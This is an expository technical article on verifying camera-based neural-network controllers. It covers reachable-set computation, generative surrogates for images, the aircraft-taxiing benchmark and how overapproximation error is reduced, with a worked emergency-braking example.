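# Verifying High-Dimensional Autonomous Controllers with Generative Models and Low-Dimensional Approximations

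## What it means to verify a controller, and why camera images make it hard

A neural-network controller is a trained network that turns sensor readings into commands, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers usually judge one by running it many times, in simulation or on a test track. Closed-loop verification aims to prove mathematically that the vehicle stays out of danger from every starting point in a stated range, including those that were never tested. Tools for such proofs work reasonably well when the controller takes a few measured quantities as input, but they fail when it takes camera images.

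### The loop and its reachable sets

Take the aircraft that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, steered along a simulated runway. Two numbers determine how it moves next: its distance *p* from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error *θ*, the angle between its nose and the runway. Together they make up the state. The aircraft taxis at a constant speed *v* of 5 metres per second, and the distance *L* between its front and back wheels is 5 metres. If the steering angle is *φ*, then after a time Δt

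*p* becomes *p* + *v* Δt sin *θ*, and

*θ* becomes *θ* + (*v*/*L*) Δt tan *φ*.

A camera on the wing supplies an image, the observation. A network estimates *p* and *θ* from the image, and a fixed rule, *φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*, turns the estimates into an action that brings the aircraft back towards the centre line. The action produces a new state, which produces a new image, and the closed loop repeats. Because a bad estimate moves the aircraft and changes every image that follows, checking the network image by image cannot show whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

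Suppose the aircraft may start anywhere within 8 metres of the centre line, with its heading at most 2 degrees away from the line's direction. The states it could be in after one step form a region of the plane of *p* and *θ*, called the reachable set at step one. Each later step has its own reachable set, and the sequence of these sets up to a chosen time horizon is the reachable tube. The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line, so the aircraft is safe over that horizon if no set in the tube contains a state with *p* above 10 or below −10.

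Computing these sets exactly is infeasible for most networks, so tools compute an overapproximation, often a box that contains the true reachable set plus some padding. If the box stays clear of the runway's edge at every step, the aircraft is safe. If the box extends to 10.3 metres, 30 centimetres past the edge, the aircraft might really get there, or the excess might be padding. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore treats a clear miss as sufficient for safety and every other result as inconclusive. Showing that a system is unsafe takes different evidence, such as a simulated run that leaves the runway. Proving that the aircraft reaches a goal, such as getting close to the centre line, requires the whole box to lie inside the target region at some step.

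A common way to limit the padding is to divide the state space into small boxes, called cells, that the tool verifies one at a time. Katz and colleagues bounded the steering angle over each cell, worked out where the aircraft could be one step later, and noted which cells that region overlapped. They marked the cells beyond the runway's edge, then kept marking any cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked cell, until there were no more to mark. The unmarked cells are proved safe, while marked cells on the runway are unresolved and don't necessarily mean that the controller fails.

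A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the system, as modelled, is unsafe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound. A sound proof also covers only what is in the model. The two formulas above leave out wind and slipping tyres, so a proof about them covers neither. Software that implements a sound method can still give wrong answers because of bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a yearly contest for verification software in which a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. One set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch unsound programs.

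### How a verifier bounds a network

A neural-network verifier takes a network and a box of inputs, and returns bounds on the output that hold for every input in the box. Most of these networks alternate weighted sums with a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Interval bounds are the simplest technique. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input, then works through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. This is fast, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, suppose two neurons both copy an input *x* that lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1.

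Linear relaxation keeps those links. For example, if a ReLU's input *x* lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and the line 0.75*x* + 0.75. The verifier bounds each ReLU between two such lines and combines them through the layers, until it has two linear functions of the original inputs, one below the network's output and one above it. A linear function takes its extreme values at the corners of a box, so the final limits are easy to compute. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared interval bounds with linear relaxation on four simulated control tasks, over 20 steps each. Interval bounds gave a range for the safety margin 1.8 to 53 times as wide as linear relaxation did. Linear relaxation took 11 to 14 times as long, but still only a second or two per box.

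If the limits are too wide to decide the question, the verifier can split the problem by halving the box and bounding each half, or by treating the two cases of a ReLU, on and off, as separate problems. Narrower pieces give tighter limits. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the property for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

So far, this covers only the network. To follow the vehicle, a tool repeats three steps: it bounds the action over the current box of states, pushes the box and the action bounds through the equations of motion, and starts again from the resulting box. For example, if a taxiing aircraft has *p* between 2.0 and 2.2 metres and *θ* between 1 and 1.5 degrees, and the network estimates both perfectly, the steering rule gives angles between −2.29 and −1.92 degrees. Applying the equations of motion to the state and steering ranges, with Δt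 equal to one second, gives *p* between 2.09 and 2.33 metres and *θ* between −1.29 and −0.42 degrees.

The box is correct but already too big. The true range of *θ* is only −1.07 to −0.64 degrees, half as wide as the box's range. The box is too wide because the calculation combined the largest heading error with a steering angle that belongs to the smallest, and the two cannot occur together. The next step starts from this oversized box and adds more excess width.

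### Pixels, neurons and state variables

Researchers call a verification problem high-dimensional for at least three reasons, and a method that cures one can leave the others as they were.

One obvious difficulty is the number of pixels. Katz and colleagues divided each of the aircraft's two state variables into 128 bins, which makes a manageable 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. The controller's input is an image of 8 by 16 pixels, about as small as a usable image can be. Dividing each of those 128 pixels into just two bins, dark and bright, would make 2¹²⁸ cells, or roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked a billion cells every second would need about 10²² years to check them all.

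A verifier does not have to divide its input space into a grid, though, and pixel count alone is less of a barrier than these figures suggest. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe includes an image classifier with 150,528 input values, but each question about it covers only small changes to some or all of the pixels in a single photograph, so the input box is narrow despite its many dimensions. Verification becomes hard when the box must contain every image a vehicle's camera might record along its way. The box is then wide, the bounds are loose, and there are too many dimensions along which to split it.

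The size of the network also makes verification harder, separately from the number of inputs. Every layer can add padding, and every ReLU that might be either on or off is another candidate for splitting. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) contrasts state-based controllers, which have several layers with dozens of neurons, with image controllers, which may have hundreds of layers with thousands. A large network can still have very few inputs, as some networks in the 2026 contest show.

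| Network in the contest | Input values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 4 | 203,000 |
| Generator of road scenes joined to a network that checks them | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million |

*Figures from Ladner and colleagues.*

Even without a camera, a drone's state takes twelve numbers to describe its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation, and dividing each into 128 bins would make about 2 × 10²⁵ cells. Tools that propagate boxes step by step avoid the full grid and can handle larger problems. On a standard set of twelve problems whose controllers work directly from the state, Akinwande and colleagues obtained a result for ten. No tool in their comparison solved the other two, which were a quadrotor with twelve state variables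 followed for 50 steps and a spacecraft docking problem with only four, followed for 40. Their method did compute reachable sets for an airplane with twelve state variables over 20 steps. Difficulty therefore depends on the length of the horizon and the dynamics as well as the number of state variables.

### The set of images that nobody can write down

Even with unlimited computing power, someone verifying the controller would still have to specify which images to cover. The states are easy to specify, with *p* between −10 and 10 metres and *θ* between −10 and 10 degrees. For the images, as Katz and colleagues point out, one would need to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway, and no one has such a definition.

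The proof must specify which images correspond to which state, so even a complete set of runway images would not be enough. If the verifier allowed any runway image at any position, an aircraft near the left edge could receive the view from the right edge, steer further left and roll onto the grass. No controller could be verified under that assumption. Allowing every possible image would be worse, because that includes pure static, and nothing constrains how the network responds to static.

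Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the controller's observation as *h*(*s*, *ξ*), where *s* is the state and *ξ* is everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. If the controller works from the state directly, *h* returns *s*, and the tools described so far apply. When *h* is a camera, it has no closed-form description, so a verifier has no formula for the observation to compute with.

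Much of the research on verifying image networks avoids this by starting from one real image and letting each pixel vary slightly, by 1/255 in one of the contest's problem sets. This is a sensible way to model sensor noise, but it poorly represents differences between runway images, such as the lighting and skid marks that Katz and colleagues mention. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, observe that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel at once, so pixel bounds wide enough to allow for the turn would be too loose to be meaningful.

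Widening the bounds does not help, as the example of a painted stripe shows. The stripe occupies the fifth column of pixels in one image and the sixth in the next, after the aircraft has drifted a little. The smallest box that contains both images lets every pixel in both columns range from dark to bright independently. It therefore also contains images of a runway with two stripes, with no stripe, and many with the stripe broken into a checkerboard. Because the controller infers its position from the stripe, it has no right answer to give for most of the images in the box, but the verifier must still bound its response to all of them.

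For some scenes, the relation between state and image can be worked out exactly. Estornell and colleagues do this for simulated tasks such as a double pendulum. They split the image into the pendulum's two arms, use the joint angles to derive how each arm rotates and shifts on the screen, and bound the pixels from this. This gives a true overapproximation of the reachable set without a learned image model. The method requires a scene made of a few parts that move in known ways. Katz and colleagues say of earlier geometric methods that real scenes often have no such exact mapping, and Geng, Baldauf and colleagues add that someone has to build a new model for each system.

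### Proving something about a substitute

The alternative is to verify a surrogate, a model that stands in for whichever part of the system is too hard to analyze. One approach replaces the camera with an image generator, often a conditional GAN (a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones), which draws the view for a given state. The generator is then joined to the controller. In the taxiing example, the combined network takes four numbers, the two state variables and two latent variables that vary the picture, and returns the values needed to set the steering angle. The image is now a layer in the middle of the network, so nobody has to specify a set of images by hand.

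The other approach replaces the controller, its perception or the physical system with a lower-dimensional counterpart. Geng et al. (2023) trained small controllers to imitate an image-based one while taking the state as input. They computed reachable tubes for the small controllers, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to estimate how far the two kinds of system diverge, and enlarged the tubes by that amount.

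Either way, the verifier proves a theorem about the substitute, and it remains to determine what that theorem implies about the real aircraft. If the generator never produces a wet runway, a proof that covers every image it can produce does not apply to rainy conditions. Geng and colleagues write that the certificates for their 2025 camera model hold only for the loop that contains the model, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world models to the camera they replace. Enlarging a tube by a measured discrepancy does extend the conclusion to the original controller, but the conclusion then holds with a certain probability for a starting state drawn at random, rather than for all starting states.

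## Replacing the camera with an image generator

Several later methods for verifying image-based controllers build on a surrogate that Katz and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, a set of slides by Katz (2023), describes the method in three steps: train a generator to approximate the plausible images, join it to the controller and verify the combined system, and measure how many real images the generator can reproduce.

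### One network from state to action

A generator *G* takes a state *s* and a few latent variables *z*, and returns an image *G*(*z*, *s*). The controller *F* takes an image and returns an action. Connecting the generator's output layer to the controller's input layer makes a single network,

*N*(*z*, *s*) = *F*(*G*(*z*, *s*)),

which goes from state and latent variables straight to an action. Joining them changes no weights, so the controller inside *N* is the same one that would steer behind a real camera.

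An engineer can now use the verifier to find which actions *N* can produce for any state in a cell and any latent value in a chosen range. An image counts as possible at a state if the generator produces it from that state and some latent value in that range.

In the taxiing study, four inputs determine 128 pixels, so the possible images form a curved four-dimensional surface inside a 128-dimensional space. If the generator is good, that surface contains no static and no runways with two centre stripes. A crude verifier can still let such images back in. Interval bounds would limit each pixel's brightness separately, so the verifier would again have to allow every combination of values within those limits, including double stripes and checkerboards. Linear relaxation does better because it bounds every pixel by functions of the same four inputs, which keeps much of the link between a stripe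 leaving one column and appearing in the next. Having only four inputs therefore helps only if the verifier keeps track of them through the image layer.

The combined network is differentiable from state to action, so one can use it to adjust the controller's weights to make the loop safer, as well as to check the loop afterwards. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Kantaros and Vorobeychik combine conditional generators with reachability analysis and train the controller by gradient descent on a safety loss.

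### Training the generator to draw a given state

The generator's opponent in a GAN, or generative adversarial network, is the discriminator *D*. It receives either a real image from the training set or a generated one, and returns its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image is real. In the standard formulation, training adjusts the discriminator to lower the loss

−log *D*(*o*) − log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))),

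averaged over real images *o* and random latent variables *z*, and adjusts the generator to lower

−log *D*(*G*(*z*)).

Suppose the discriminator gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. With natural logarithms, the discriminator's loss is 0.33 and the generator's is 1.61. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.5, its loss falls to 0.69 and the discriminator's rises to 0.80. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image.

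A plain GAN of this sort would be little help to a verifier, even if its images were realistic, because *z* would encode the aircraft's position and heading in an uncontrolled way. The verifier could not generate only the views from 3 metres left of the centre line. A conditional GAN solves this by giving the state to both networks. The discriminator's output becomes *D*(*o*, *s*) for a real image and *D*(*G*(*z*, *s*), *s*) for a generated one. Because every real image comes with its true state, the discriminator learns to reject a realistic runway image that belongs to a different position. The generator must therefore produce the view that matches the state, and *z* accounts for whatever differs between images from the same state.

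An image generator can also be trained without an adversary, by minimising the squared pixel error between its predicted image and the real image for each state. This works if the state fully determines the image. If several different images share a state, the prediction with the smallest error is their average, which is blurry. The controller's response to that blurry image is poor evidence of how it would respond to any of the real ones.

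### Earlier proofs about single outputs

Researchers had already used generators to verify networks that process one image at a time. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) studied a network that detects 40 attributes of a face, such as "bald" or "young". It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The autoencoder turned a photograph and its mirror image into two points in latent space. Points on the straight line between the two decode to images of a head turning from one side to the other. Turning the head should not change the detector's output, and the paper aimed to prove this for the infinitely many images along the line.

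A ReLU network turns a straight line into a chain of straight segments, which a program can follow exactly. The chain can gain segments at every layer until the computer runs out of memory, so Mirman and colleagues replaced groups of short segments with boxes, which loses some precision but keeps the result sound. With networks of nearly 100,000 neurons in total, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same throughout the turn. In a second test, which added a moustache to a face, they proved that 30 attributes did not change. The answer for "no beard" did change, and they showed that it stays the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the path.

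Existing verifiers that draw one convex shape around all the images could not prove any of this. As in the two-stripe problem, any convex shape that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which here is a face looking both ways at once. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) later treated a wider range of image changes as directions in latent space.

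A latent path like this has no physical coordinates, so it could not be used in a control loop. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) came closer in *Generate and Verify*. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker using a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network on 10,000 images from a driving simulator to generate that image from the true distance and the car's angle to the line, then fed its output to the first. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and tried to prove that the estimate is within 25 centimetres of the truth throughout each cell.

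The solver proved 218 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer for 126. The whole run took about 208 hours. Each counterexample gives a distance and an angle, so an engineer knows where the car was when its estimate went wrong. In a second experiment, the marker could have a gap, and a latent variable controlled the gap's width. Even with a redesigned estimation network and the permitted error doubled, the solver proved only 89 of 242 cells correct.

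These proofs test the accuracy of the position estimate against a limit that someone chose, 25 centimetres. If the estimate is off by 30 centimetres in one cell, the car may still be far from the edge of the road, and it may correct itself when the next image arrives. A lane-keeping system could also meet the limit in every cell and still have a steering rule that runs it off the road. Katz and colleagues added the steering rule and the equations of motion to the analysis, which let them drop the accuracy requirement and check directly whether the aircraft leaves the runway. A large error is then acceptable wherever the aircraft can recover from it.

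### The taxiing benchmark

The taxiing problem comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), which simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan at an airport in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A camera on the aircraft's right wing takes one picture per second. A program cuts the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each picture, converts the rest to grey, and divides it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which gives the image of 8 by 16 pixels. Favouring the brightest pixels presumably helps to preserve the painted lines. The program then shifts all the values so that the mean brightness is always 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to lighting.

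Images this small need only a small network, and Julian and colleagues used one with 32 ReLUs in three layers. In 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud cover, starting up to 5 metres off centre and 20 degrees off course, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. They then searched for sequences of small pixel changes that would make it fail. When each pixel could change by up to 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found a sequence that drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 0.027 it found none, though this does not prove that none exists.

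Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images reduced to the same 8 by 16 pixels. Its inputs were the state and two latent variables. They first tried a convolutional GAN, the type of network that usually produces the best images. It generated convincing runways but was too hard for the verification tools to handle, which needed a plain network of a few fully connected layers with ReLUs.

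Training such a network directly as a GAN failed because of mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few images that fool the discriminator. Mode collapse is a more serious problem for verification than for most uses of GANs, because it makes the results look better. If the generator draws nearly the same runway for every *z*, the controller's input varies less, so the bounds on the steering angle become narrower and more cells pass. The proof is still valid, but it covers a much smaller range of images.

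Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by distillation, which means training a small network to copy a large one. They used the convolutional generator to produce images for many combinations of state and latent variables, then trained a four-layer network to produce the same images from the same inputs. This training is supervised and needs no discriminator, because every input has a known correct output. The small network retained the variety that the large generator had learned.

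The small generator is an imperfect copy of the large one, but the proof does not require a bound on the copying errors. The verifier uses only the small generator, and the theorem applies to the images that generator produces. Copying errors still matter because, like the large generator's own errors, they move the images further from the camera's. The recall check therefore has to use the small generator too.

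Researchers continue to use the benchmark. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the taxiing controller as its first case study, and the 2026 verification contest still includes the combined generator and controller among its problems.

### One cell, one second

Once the networks are combined, the rest of the method treats the controller as if it read the state directly. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) repeats the study and gives the details needed to follow a step by hand. The 128 × 128 grid covers positions up to 11 metres either side of the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees either way, so each cell is about 17 centimetres wide and 0.47 degrees high. The controller sets a steering angle once per second and holds it while the equations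 of motion advance in steps of 0.05 seconds.

In one cell, *p* lies between 5.50 and 5.67 metres and *θ* between 3.75 and 4.22 degrees, so the aircraft is well off centre and its nose points slightly outwards. If the network estimated the state perfectly, the steering rule would give angles between −6.05 and −5.72 degrees. The actual estimates are imperfect and change with the latent variables, so the verifier bounds the angle over the whole cell and the whole latent range, −0.8 to 0.8 for each variable. Suppose, for illustration, that it returns −7.5 to −5 degrees.

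Since the speed is 5 metres per second and the wheels are 5 metres apart, the heading turns at a rate of tan *φ* radians per second. Over one second, it turns between 5.01 and 7.54 degrees back towards the centre line. The new heading is therefore between 3.75 − 7.54 = −3.79 degrees (the lowest old heading with the hardest turn) and 4.22 − 5.01 = −0.79 degrees (the highest old heading with the gentlest turn).

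The same reasoning bounds the position. The aircraft ends up furthest out if it starts at 5.67 metres with a heading of 4.22 degrees and turns gently, which puts it at 5.83 metres after twenty small steps. The opposite extreme puts it at 5.51 metres. Two calculations per variable are enough because the new state only increases with the old position, the old heading and the steering angle, a property Katz and colleagues also used.

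The resulting box spans two columns and eight rows of the grid, so the starting cell has 16 successors. With perfect estimates it would have only four. The other twelve come from the wider steering range, which reflects the controller's errors, the variety of the generated images and any slack in the verifier's bounds. The illustrative range is fairly realistic, since Cai and colleagues counted 18 successors for a cell of the actual system.

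The proof covers every value of the latent variables at every step and allows them to change from one second to the next. Whatever they represent, such as skid marks or a shadow, can therefore appear, vanish and reappear in any order. A real runway is less erratic, so in this respect the surrogate produces harsher conditions than the camera would.

### From single steps to the whole run

The verifier has to bound the network's output only once for each of the 16,384 cells, because the controller does not change over time. Each cell then has a fixed list of successors, and the verifier uses these lists to address both questions about the aircraft.

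The backward marking of cells, which settles whether the aircraft can leave the runway, comes down to one formula. Write *M*(*c*) = 1 for a marked cell, which at the start means any cell that extends beyond the runway's edge, and 0 for an unmarked one. For every cell on the runway,

*M*(*c*) = the largest *M*(*c*′) among the successors *c*′ of *c*,

and the program applies this rule repeatedly until nothing changes. The cell in the example stays unmarked only if all 16 of its successors do. When the process stops, every successor of an unmarked cell is itself unmarked, and so are the successors of those. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can therefore never reach a marked one, however long it taxis. A finite calculation has settled an infinite run.

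*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) develops a more general form of this rule for aircraft collision avoidance, where the motion is partly random. The general rule gives each cell an upper bound on the probability of disaster. The paper's example is a vehicle on a slippery surface that moves in its intended direction 70 per cent of the time and slides in each of the other three directions 10 per cent of the time. A cell's bound is the average over these four outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation assumes that the vehicle takes the worst action the network might choose and that each outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach. The taxiing model has no random motion, so there is a single outcome with probability 1, and the bound can only be 0 or 1.

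Katz and colleagues could not prove every cell safe, and no method could, because some starting states lead to failure even with perfect estimates. For example, an aircraft that starts 9 metres from the centre with its nose 20 degrees outwards steers back at 15.5 degrees but still crosses the 10-metre line within a second. If its nose points 20 degrees inwards instead, it rolls safely towards the centre. Two opposite corners of the grid, where the aircraft is near one side and heading off it, therefore have to remain marked. Whether the marked cells around those corners are safe is unresolved.

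Forward reachability answers the second question, whether the controller brings the aircraft to the centre. The program starts with all the cells within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the runway's direction, replaces them with their successors, and repeats. Katz and colleagues found that the set shrinks towards the centre line and converges after 16 seconds. Once a step returns the same set of cells it started with, every later step does too, so the aircraft stays in that region indefinitely.

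Cai and colleagues reran the original method from the same starting set. It converged after 22 seconds to 661 cells, about 4 per cent of the grid, and their own tighter method reduced this to 240 cells. The final set still has some width because the generated images vary, the estimates are slightly off and each step rounds outwards to whole cells.

An aircraft can run off the runway and still converge to the centre line. Under perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres from the centre line with its nose pointing 10 degrees outwards swings out to about 10.3 metres, past the runway's edge, before it turns back. The forward calculation counts such a start as a success, while the backward one marks it as unsafe. An operator would need both results, and could rely on them together only for starting states that lie in the forward set and in an unmarked cell.

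Both results also assume one steering decision per second, which is slow for a moving aircraft. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a faster controller usually steers better, but this kind of analysis proves a smaller area safe for it, because the same stretch of taxiing takes more steps and each step adds to the overestimate of where the aircraft could be.

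## Why computed reachable sets grow too large, and how they are tightened

Padding in a reachable set can prevent a proof that a safe cell is safe, because the cell stays unresolved whenever the padding touches an unsafe state. It never makes an unsafe system look safe. In the worst case, every safe cell stays unresolved. On a braking problem with 10,000 cells, one analysis proved no cells safe, and a later one proved 6,536 cells of the same system safe.

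### Where the padding comes from

Imagine a vehicle at distance *x* from a wall. At each step the controller issues the action *u* = −0.5*x*, and the vehicle moves to

*x*′ = *x* + *u*.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives *x*′ = 0.5*x*, so the distance halves at every step and the vehicle never reaches the wall. If the distance starts between 1 and 2, it is between 0.5 and 1 after one step and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two, so the width of the reachable set shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

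Now suppose a tool bounds the state and the action separately. For *x* between 1 and 2, the action lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the lower limits gives 0 and adding the upper limits gives 1.5, so the width of the computed set grows from 1 to 1.5. At the next step, the action lies between −0.75 and 0, which puts the state between −0.75 and 1.5, a width of 2.25. The computed set now includes positions past the wall. Its width grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 after ten steps, when the true width is less than 0.001.

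The lower limit of 0 comes from pairing *x* = 1 with *u* = −1, which is the action for *x* = 2. The standard name for this is the dependency problem (*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2022). Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that such a calculation treats the controller as an adversary. It allows the worst action in the range at every state, so the analysis loses the corrections that make feedback control work.

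Computed sets also grow because of the shapes used to store them. The true set after one step of taxiing has slanted or curved sides, so a tool that stores only boxes must enclose it in a larger upright rectangle. Cai and colleagues use "one-step error" for all the excess that arises within a single control period, including this excess and the excess from losing the link between state and action.

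Their other category, multi-step error, comes from rounding the result out to whole cells before the next step begins. It occurs even when the tool computes each step exactly. Suppose the tool applies *x*′ = 0.5*x* on a grid of cells one unit wide. The starting cell, from 1 to 2, leads to the range from 0.5 to 1, which rounds out to the cell from 0 to 1. That cell leads to the range from 0 to 0.5, which rounds out to the same cell again. The computed set therefore stays one unit wide and extends to the wall at every later step.

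### Bounding the loop as one network

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by adding the equations of motion to the network that already contains the generator and the controller. The verifier then bounds the next state directly, without computing a separate range for the action. In the wall example, a verifier that uses linear relaxation would then find the coefficient 0.5 and return the exact answer.

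The simplest way to combine the network with the equations of motion is to attach the equations as one more layer. This failed for the taxiing aircraft because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle ran past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite, and it could not produce usable bounds after that. Cai and colleagues instead computed the network's outputs exactly, using a tool that represents them as flat-sided regions, each still linked to the inputs that produce it. They then treated the aircraft's motion as linear within each region and added the largest error this could cause. This method is sound and gives much tighter results, but it works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

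One way to reduce multi-step error is to unroll the loop. Two copies of the composed network, joined end to end, map the current state to the state two steps later, so the verifier rounds to the grid only once every two steps. The verifier must still bound the state after the first step, because otherwise it could miss an aircraft that leaves the runway at an odd-numbered step and returns by the next.

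For the taxiing cell that had 18 possible successors under the original method, composition leaves 13. After two steps, the original method reaches 55 cells, composition reaches 40, and composition with two-step unrolling reaches 25. Over a whole run, composition alone shrinks the final set from 661 cells to 383, and adding two-step unrolling shrinks it to 240.

In that run, all three methods show that the aircraft converges to the centre, so the improvement only makes the result more precise. When the safety margin is smaller, the improvement can determine whether the proof succeeds. After Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that an aircraft starting within 9 metres of the centre line stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, which converges more slowly, both new methods succeeded and the original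 failed again.

Unrolling takes a lot of computation, because each extra step adds another copy of the generator and controller and two more latent variables. Analysing all the taxiing cells took 51 machine-hours with one step and 3,955 with two.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

As a harder test, Cai and colleagues used an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and its state consists of its distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. A generator produces a 32-by-32-pixel image of the view at a given distance. One network estimates the distance from the image, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command, 20 times per second. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero.

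The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. Many are unsafe whatever the controller does. According to Akinwande and colleagues, who read the constants from the released model, the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared with no braking command and at 7.93 with a full one. Even with full braking, it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions in simulations from 3,463 cells.

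With composition but no unrolling, the method could not prove any of the remaining cells safe. These include the cell where the car is furthest from the obstacle and almost stationary, between 59.4 and 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. In the model, such a car actually stops within three steps, after rolling less than 3 centimetres. But in the first step it can roll 1.5 centimetres, which takes a small part of the computed set into the neighbouring cell, and rounding then adds the whole of that cell. The fastest car in the set has slowed by 0.13 metres per second, which is too little to leave the lowest row of the grid, so rounding restores its original speed too. This repeats, and after a hundred steps, or five seconds, the computed set has spread across the full 60 metres and reached the obstacle.

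Unrolling helps because the car moves further between roundings. Two-step analysis proved 384 cells safe, and three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 unresolved. Beyond three steps, the joined network became too slow to analyse.

A lower control frequency has a similar effect, since each step then lasts longer.

| Controller | Collision in simulation | Safe, one step | Safe, two steps | Safe, three steps | Unresolved |
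|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

*Cells out of 10,000, from Cai and colleagues. The last column counts what remains after three-step analysis.*

The number of cells proved safe depends mostly on how much time passes between roundings. With a tenth of a second between roundings, it is 384 for two steps at 20 Hz and 390 for one step at 10 Hz. With a fifth of a second, it is 2,892 for two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 for one step at 5 Hz.

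Slowing the controller from 20 Hz to 5 Hz to obtain a proof makes the car perform slightly worse. In simulation, collisions occur in 4.4 per cent more cells at the lower rate. The proof also applies only to the 5 Hz controller, so an engineer cannot use it to verify the controller at 20 Hz.

### Settling the remaining cells

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues returned to the 20 Hz version with the same grayscale generator and resolved every cell. They combined several analyses, each run on the cells that the earlier ones had not resolved.

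The procedure begins with falsification, the search for a run that ends in a collision. The program draws 5,000 combinations of starting state and latent values from each cell, simulates them, and recomputes any collision in higher-precision arithmetic. One collision marks the whole cell as unsafe, even if most of the states in it are fine. This step takes the least computation and avoids futile attempts to prove that unsafe cells are safe.

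Forward analysis then follows each remaining cell separately, for up to 238 steps or 11.9 seconds. It carries the box of possible states from one step to the next instead of rounding it to the grid. The cell is safe if the upper bound on the speed reaches zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive. If this check fails, the program adjusts the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU, which can tighten the bounds without affecting soundness. It also cuts the cell into as many as 36 smaller boxes, or 144 for a few difficult cells, and every box must pass.

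Akinwande and colleagues use the term symbolic analysis for a version of unrolling that bounds several steps together to preserve the links between them. In *Closing the Loop*, they had already built the same idea into a verifier for controllers that read the state directly. That verifier puts the motion and the network in a single graph that covers the whole horizon.

Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which earlier states could lead to it. This can rule out false alarms from a forward calculation. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, suppose that only positions at or below −0.5 are dangerous. Bounding state and action separately puts the vehicle between 0 and 1.5 after one step, which is safe, and between −0.75 and 1.5 after two, which overlaps the danger. But the vehicle lands at or below −0.5 only if 0.5*x* ≤ −0.5, so it must have been at or below −1 one step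 earlier. The forward set after one step contains no such position, so the second step is also safe and the overlap was due to overestimation.

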